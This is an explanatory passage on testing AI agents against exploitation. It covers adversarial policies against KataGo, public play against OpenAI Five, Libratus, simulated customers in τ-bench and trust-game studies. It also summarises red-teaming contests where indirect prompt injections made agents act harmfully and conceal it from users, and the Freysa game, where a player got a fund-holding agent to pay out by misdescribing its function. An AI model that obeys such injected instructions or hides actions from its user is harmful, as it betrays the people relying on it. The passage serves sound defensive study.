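Researchers can't calculate that 61% from the log, because it depends on how people react to a defence that didn't exist when the makers collected the data. They have to let someone attack the defended agent and see what happens.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is a good test of whether simulated exploiters cover what people invent, because a program trains on the same board that it later plays on. Its failures can't be due to an unrealistic simulation, so they must come from the opponents it practised against.

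In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned mostly by playing against itself. The researchers trained an attacker in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position to predict its moves, but had no access to the network's weights.

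The researchers' first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

A repeat of the search against the patched version of KataGo found a different weakness. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before it loses the ring. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at a setting far stronger than the best human players, and still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions before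 each move. The attacker plays badly by ordinary standards, and amateurs beat it.

KataGo had therefore become superhuman against normal play without learning to handle one of the most damaging strategies an opponent could use. Its developer then started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions where an opponent was building this trap. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after further training against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of games with a slightly different version of the same trap.

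Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the developer's practice positions, which KataGo had by then trained on for longer. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the network's design had caused the weakness.

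| Defence | Original attacker wins | Newly trained attacker wins | New attacker's computing, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions | 0% | 92% | 8% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Rarely | 90% | 26% |
| Different network | 2.5% | 78% | Not stated |

The defenders searched to different depths in these tests, so the rows don't show which defence was best. But every defence failed against an attacker trained specifically to beat it.

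Most of the new attacks still used a ring of stones. They differed in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it, and a person who understands the trick can deal with all of them about equally easily. The Go programs practised against many attacks from this one family and still lost to new ones, because they had learned to defend against particular rings without learning the general idea. This matters for the earlier estimate that the camera agent might need only 2,900 encounters, which assumed that meeting one trick would protect it against the whole family.

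One attacker also found a different kind of trick. It got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, which later revived a dead group of the attacker's stones. The attacker won 91% of games against a version of KataGo that had trained on ring positions for a year, though it did worse when KataGo searched more deeply.

The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of its games against the program trained over nine rounds when that program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, and that the field needs faster ways to produce varied attacks.

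The camera agent might be safer than KataGo in one respect, because KataGo's attackers practised against a frozen copy of it for as long as they liked, while a dishonest seller may have no copy and risks being blocked each time an attempt fails. The camera agent is worse off in most other respects. For example, KataGo's opponents can only place a stone or pass, while a seller can write anything.

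### The public matches against OpenAI Five

People have also found weaknesses that remained after a huge amount of simulated practice. The program OpenAI Five learned to play Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, by playing against itself. On 13 April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0. From 18 to 21 April, OpenAI let the public play against it to find out whether creative or unfamiliar play could beat it consistently, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In a blog post just before the public matches, Irpan (2019) predicted that someone would find a gimmicky strategy that the program handled badly.

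OpenAI Five won 7,215 games and lost 42, or 0.6%, according to ONE Esports. OpenAI counted games that people abandoned as wins for the program, so people may have done slightly better than this suggests. One team won ten games in a row with the same strategy, split-pushing, in which players spread out and attack several parts of the map at once. This may have worked because OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles.

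WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that a second team had a winning streak. OpenAI had switched off the program's learning for the event, so a method that worked once could keep working.

If every team had a 0.6% chance of winning each game, a given team's chance of winning ten in a row would be less than one in a billion billion. The team that did this may have been much better than most, but its consistent method suggests that it had also found a real weakness. Someone who saw only the program's average success rate of 99.4% would have almost no reason to suspect this.

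People found it with surprisingly little play. GamesBeat reports that the public games added up to 10.7 years of playing time, about as much as the program generated every 12 minutes when it trained against itself. Another 12 minutes of self-play would hardly have mattered, but thousands of people tried things that copies of the program apparently had not tried enough.

### What people and automated search each miss

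The Go attacks show that people miss weaknesses too. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it to practise and analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited either weakness before the automated search found it.

Once the search had found the ring trick, however, people could use it. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer help. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would normally make a professional almost certain to win. A simulated exploiter can therefore reveal a weakness that people could use but haven't noticed.

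Studies of language models published in 2025 give mixed results on whether people or programs are better at finding weaknesses:

| Study | Result | Difficulty in interpreting it |
|---|---|---|
| *The Attacker Moves Second* | At least one person succeeded in each of 29 scenarios that an automated search also attempted | Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, but the search ran once |
| *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* | Automated attempts succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, out of 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges | Only 5.2% of attacks used automation |
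| *AutoRedTeamer* | Attacks that people devised succeeded 75% of the time, attacks that an AI agent proposed 78%, and both together 82% | The text gives 86% for the combination |

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) counts a scenario as broken if anyone succeeds. This puts the automated search at a disadvantage, but it reflects the situation of a public agent, which many people can attack.

Skilled participants may have been more likely to automate, and people may have automated mainly on challenges that suited it. Either would explain some of the large gap in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), so the gap doesn't mean that automation would have helped everyone equally.

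The combined result in *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) suggests that human and automated attacks partly complement each other, although the gain is small. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) supports this with examples from earlier research. Automated searches find strange-looking inputs that people often miss, and people have discovered some strategies that work on many models but don't emerge naturally from automated searches.

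The overlap between two searches also gives a rough idea of what both have missed. Suppose human testers find 40 weaknesses in the camera agent, an automated search finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The search found half of the weaknesses that people found. If it also found half of all the others, the total is:

40 × 50 / 20 = 100

The two lists contain 70 different weaknesses, so about 30 of the estimated 100 remain unfound. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that the search is equally likely to find a weakness whether or not people find it easily. If people and the search both mainly find the easy weaknesses, the real total is higher than 100. If they specialise in different kinds, the overlap is small and the estimate may be too high. The estimate also leaves out weaknesses that neither could find.

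### Simulated customers who are too polite

An exploiter population also needs simulated honest partners, and these can be unrealistic even when the exploiters are realistic. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline and a shop, to compare 451 people playing the customer with 31 language models in the same role. They kept the agent and the 165 tasks the same.

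The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most general-purpose models made the task easier than people did. They gave the agent all the information at once, stayed polite, and often tried another approach when a person would have complained. The agent did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with real people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty following the instructions.

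The researchers also scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembled people. The best one scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. Using a more capable model didn't reliably raise the score. In a small test, they told one model how real customers behave. Some of its habits became more lifelike, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

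These participants were acting as ordinary customers and weren't trying to cheat anyone, so the study doesn't measure how realistic simulated exploiters are. It does show how an agent could learn to suspect the wrong people. Only 1.0% of the messages from customers simulated by GPT-4o were short, compared with 29.0% of those from people. Suppose exploiters send short messages 10% of the time, both in the simulation and in reality. The agent would then compare:

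simulation: 0.10 / 0.01 = 10

real customers: 0.10 / 0.29 ≈ 0.34

In the simulation, a short message multiplies the odds that the customer is an exploiter by ten, but with real customers it cuts those odds by about two thirds. So an agent that learned from the simulation would be suspicious of someone who just writes "hi, need a refund".

Automatic marking of tasks can also mislead an agent. In the same study, people judged that 70.6% of the conversations marked as failures had succeeded, and that a third of those marked as successes had failed or only partly succeeded. τ-bench marks tasks by whether the final database matches a single expected result. A camera market with similar marking might record a good compromise with a seller as a loss.

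Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, also had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria take over the customer's role in τ-bench. When they changed only the model that played the customer, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, so a change of simulator can be mistaken for a change in the agent.

Simulated customers made some tasks look too hard and others too easy. On the three tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans. Some of this could be chance, because the researchers sorted tasks by the results of five simulated runs each. A task that the agent completes 20% of the time on average has about a 33% chance of failing all five.

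The simulation also represented some people worse than others. Among Americans, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results differed from the real ones by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The study didn't test whether agents suspect people of fraud. But if a simulation contains few honest customers who write in a particular way, an agent trained in it has little chance to learn that such customers are honest.

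The simulated and real shops differ in a similar way, though nobody designed them as a controlled comparison. In Vending-Bench, much of the cheating comes from suppliers, while in Anthropic's office and in the newsroom it came mainly from customers. An agent could learn to handle every dishonest supplier in the simulation without getting any practice at recognising forged board minutes.

### People cheat machines more readily

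Designers could try to make simulated exploiters more realistic by training them on records of how people treat each other, but those records could understate how readily people exploit an AI. In nine experiments reported in *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), people played economic games with either another person or an AI agent. They expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person, but they cooperated with it less. The paper found that they did so only when it served their own interests, and that they felt guilty about exploiting people but not about exploiting AI.

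One of the games was a trust game with two players. The first can end the game with 30 points for each player, or trust the second. If trusted, the second can share, giving each player 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. The first player therefore does better on average by trusting if the chance that the second will share is above 30/70, or about 43%.

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated two of the games in Japan with 600 people and compared the results with those of 604 Americans from the earlier research. The last column shows what the first player would earn on average by trusting:

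| Second player | First player | Second player shares | First player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | Human | 75% | 52.5 |
| American | AI | 34% | 23.8 |
| Japanese | Human | 66% | 46.2 |
| Japanese | AI | 56% | 39.2 |

An AI agent that had learned from games between Americans would expect to earn 52.5 points by trusting. It would actually earn 23.8, less than the 30 it could have had by ending the game. Some people in those games would take the 100 points from other people, but much less often than people take them from an AI agent.

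In Japan, the same agent would do better by trusting. The ten-point difference between how Japanese participants treated people and AI wasn't statistically significant, though the sample was too small to rule out a real difference. Japanese participants who exploited an AI reported more guilt than Americans did, averaging 2.5 against 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. So even data on how people treat machines may not carry over between countries.

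These were single anonymous games for small sums, and people might behave differently towards an agent they expect to deal with again. It also matters who gets the machine's money. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) found that its 1,198 participants returned favours to a machine considerably more when they knew that a human would receive its earnings than when they knew nobody would. The camera agent acts for a person, so telling sellers this might reduce cheating.

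An agent's behaviour also affects how people treat it. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, had 1,152 people play ten prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner with whom they exchanged messages before the game. Participants knew whether their partners were people or language-model agents. They cooperated less with agents that always cooperated than with other people. With "fair" agents, which balanced their own interests against the joint result and occasionally broke a promise, people cooperated about as much as they did with each other.

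The fair agents also reached more agreements before playing, so their broken promises may not have caused the difference. A camera agent's owner may not want it to break promises anyway. But the experiment still reveals a problem with measuring exploitation once and then simulating it. If the makers record how people treat a generous agent and use the data to train a tougher one, people may treat the tougher agent differently, and the recorded behavior would then be out of date.

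## Inviting people to exploit the agent under limits

In invited exploitation, an agent's makers ask real people to try to exploit it, to find out how people will treat it. The makers decide beforehand who may take part, how much anyone can take and who will cover the losses. Anthropic's newsroom trial worked roughly like this, and so do public contests that offer prizes for making agents misbehave.

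The makers of the camera agent might invite 50 people to pose as sellers and let each keep up to $100 of whatever they trick the agent out of. The makers would lose at most $5,000, all of it their own money. They could also require the testers to explain their methods, which thieves have no reason to do.

### Four poker professionals against Libratus

This method had an early success in January 2017, when the poker program Libratus played four professionals in 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em over 20 days. Invited professionals had beaten an earlier program, Claudico. Its makers then scrapped it and started again, according to Communications of the ACM.

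The game is too large to solve, so Libratus began with a "blueprint", an approximate equilibrium strategy for a simplified version with fewer bet sizes. In the first two of the four betting rounds, it usually treated an unfamiliar bet as the nearest size in the blueprint. Treating $101 as $100 does little harm, but the best response to $150 may be quite different from the best response to $100 or $200. A professional who found a bet that Libratus handled badly could keep using it.

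Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, describe how the program closed these gaps:

1. After each day's play, it counted the first-round bet sizes that the four opponents had used most, and measured how far each was from the nearest size in the blueprint.
2. It used both figures to choose several sizes to work on.
3. Overnight, it computed an equilibrium strategy for responding to each one.
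4. In the morning, it added the responses whose calculations had settled down well enough.

The professionals also studied each day's hands at night, but according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold*, they never found a consistent winning strategy. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports that Libratus finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips, which is nearly $15 a hand.

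Libratus mostly used the professionals' bets to find its own weaknesses and made little attempt to exploit theirs. Exploiting them would have risked being exploited in turn, like playing paper against an opponent who can switch to scissors. Its overnight fixes were equilibrium responses, so they also worked against players it had never faced.

The fixes were probably not the main reason Libratus won. Against an older program, it roughly tied when it used only its blueprint, but won clearly when it also recalculated its strategy during each hand.

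The method suited poker because the rules were exact. Once the professionals' play had shown which situations needed work, Libratus could calculate a good response itself. Its blueprint was also sound enough for a few new responses each night to be useful, and it lost only chips when it played badly. The organisers would have paid the professionals the same $200,000 in total however much Libratus lost. They guaranteed each professional $20,000 and divided the other $120,000 according to how far each finished ahead of the worst performer.

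The camera agent's makers could copy the prizes but not the overnight calculation. If a tester gets a refund with a forged repair bill, the makers learn that the agent can be fooled this way, but no program can compute the equilibrium response to a repair bill. They have to write a new rule or train the agent on more examples, then check that it still accepts genuine bills.

### What public contests find

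Contests for AI agents attract many more people. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on one in which participants placed prompt injections in emails, files and web pages. To succeed, they had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, hide it from the user in its final reply. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a larger contest that also let people attack agents by talking to them. The last two rows are calculated from the others:

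| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize fund | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per attempt | About 10 cents | About 15 cents |
| Prize money per success | About $2.80 | About $4.60 |

In the 2026 report, success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, so people still had working methods when it ended, but many of the successes were variations on the same idea.

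Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Designers can therefore learn more about other agents from a success against the most resistant agent available than from a success against a weak one. Participants may have adapted their successes on one model for use on another, which would make the attacks look more transferable than they otherwise would. Some attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model.

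A few people strongly influenced the results. One participant submitted 63 almost identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A small invited group could easily have left this person out, which is a good reason to open a contest to strangers.

### Paying to persuade Freysa

In November 2024, players of the game Freysa paid to send messages to an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency fund and had been told never to release the money. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that the first message cost $10 and the price rose 0.78% with each message, up to a maximum of $4,500. Most of the fees went into the fund. After 482 attempts by 195 players, one player won $47,316 by misleading the agent about what one of its functions did.

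The agent had resisted more than 99% of attempts and still lost the whole fund. The loss was limited to the fund, and players had supplied much of that money, so the cost fell mainly on the losing players, who had chosen to take part.

By the end, a message cost about $449. Sending one was worthwhile only if its chance of winning the fund was at least:

$449 / $47,316 ≈ 0.95%

A high fee discourages pointless messages, but it also discourages people from trying an odd idea to see what happens. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* reports that the maximum fee for the second game was only $20, because the earlier costs had scared many people off. A player won that game in a similar way, so losing the first fund had evidently not made the agent resistant to that kind of trick.

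### What a new weakness costs

Contests paid under $5 in prize money for each success, but that understates the cost of finding the new weaknesses a designer wants, because thousands of the successes were repeats. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 broad strategies, which works out at about $1,500 in prizes per strategy. Finding a new one cost more than that, because researchers already knew some of the 27 and the figure excludes staff, computing and the time of participants who won nothing.

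No published figures allow a direct comparison with simulation. OpenAI compared the computing power used to train GPT-Red with that of another training run, but gave no price. The costs also arise differently, because a trained attacker is expensive to build and then cheap to use. Suppose it costs $1 million to train and 1 cent per attempt, while a contest costs 15 cents per attempt. The trained attacker becomes cheaper after:

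$1,000,000 / ($0.15 − $0.01) ≈ 7.1 million attempts

That is about four times as many as in the 2025 contest. The comparison assumes both find new weaknesses at the same rate per attempt, which is unlikely.

Makers can also invite people to build simulated exploiters. In the contest described in *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), participants submitted 21 automated attackers and 20 defenders. Makers can run a submitted attacker again whenever they change the agent, without recruiting anyone.

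### Why contestants are poor stand-ins for thieves

Contestants look for what the organisers ask them to find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 exercises and methods for testing AI systems by attacking them. Some instructions covered any bad behaviour, while others named a single risk. The paper also reports 22,500 automated attacks in which only the instructions varied. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. The attackers were language models, so people may respond differently. But if the camera agent's makers offer a prize for getting paid without shipping, they are unlikely to hear about sellers who stall until the buyer's deadline.

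Contestants also have less time than thieves and are often less persistent. Feffer and colleagues found that exercises lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. *APort Vault* (2026) describes a longer contest, in which people tried to make a payment agent pay someone its rules didn't allow. The contest ran from March to August 2026, but 97.7% of the attacks came in the first week.

Nobody won the top prize of $5,000 in that contest, although people made 853 attempts at the hardest level. If every attempt had an independent 0.35% chance of success, a run of 853 failures would happen only about 5% of the time:

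(1 − 0.0035)^853 ≈ 5%

The success rate for attempts like these was therefore probably below 0.35%. That is weak evidence of how the agent would fare against a thief who spends six months gaining its trust. A separate authorisation layer also had to approve payments, so the result doesn't show that the agent itself was hard to persuade.

Prizes make slow methods even less attractive. Suppose a quick trick takes two hours and works 10% of the time, while a slow one takes 40 hours of building trust and works 80% of the time. A contest pays $500 for either. In the real market, the quick trick steals $300 and the slow one steals $10,000, because the agent risks more with a seller it trusts:

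| | Quick trick, average earnings per hour | Slow trick, average earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Contest | $25 | $10 |
| Real market | $15 | $200 |

Contestants have reason to choose quick tricks even where a sensible thief would choose a slow one. The 2025 contest strengthened this bias by awarding some of its prizes for speed. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants couldn't build trust because each attack had to work in a single turn. However, they could see the agent's conversation before writing their attack, an advantage over real attackers.

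Organisers could offer a larger prize for a betrayal that follows ten honest deals, and keep the contest open long enough for someone to try it. They can't easily reproduce some other motives and methods. A rival company might pay to ruin the agent's reputation without taking money from it, and a criminal might bribe a delivery driver, which no responsible organiser would allow.

### Raising the limits in stages

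Staged release lets makers learn from people who haven't been told to look for weaknesses. They give the agent to a few users with low spending limits, study what goes wrong, and raise the limits only if losses stay acceptable. For the camera agent, the stages might look like this, with ten deals per agent in each stage and exploiters making up 1% of sellers after the first:

| Stage | Agents | Spending limit per agent | Most that all agents can lose | Deals with exploiters |
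|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited testers | 50 | $20 | $1,000 | Nearly all |
| Pilot | 500 | $50 | $25,000 | About 50 |
| Wider release | 5,000 | $200 | $1,000,000 | About 500 |

If exploiters use 50 equally common tricks, the number that the pilot can expect to meet is:

50 × (1 − 0.98^50) ≈ 32

Even if every exploiter took the full $50, 50 encounters in the pilot would cost $2,500. The same 50 encounters could cost $10,000 in the wider release. The makers could also stop the pilot once total losses reached $5,000, in case many exploiters found the same weakness. Users would need to agree to these risks.

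Security contests have also become more realistic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes an attack contest that the security company Gray Swan repeated several times up to August 2026. Gray Swan followed it with a three-week contest against agent systems that companies deploy. Repeating a contest lets developers check whether their fixes hold up against attackers who have had time to think of new attacks.

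Low limits still keep away the exploiters who would do the most damage, such as people who build fake shops, so each increase needs close monitoring. A short pilot can also miss sellers who wait before cheating. A seller who plans to deliver ten orders first, one a month, will look honest throughout a three-month pilot, however many agents take part.
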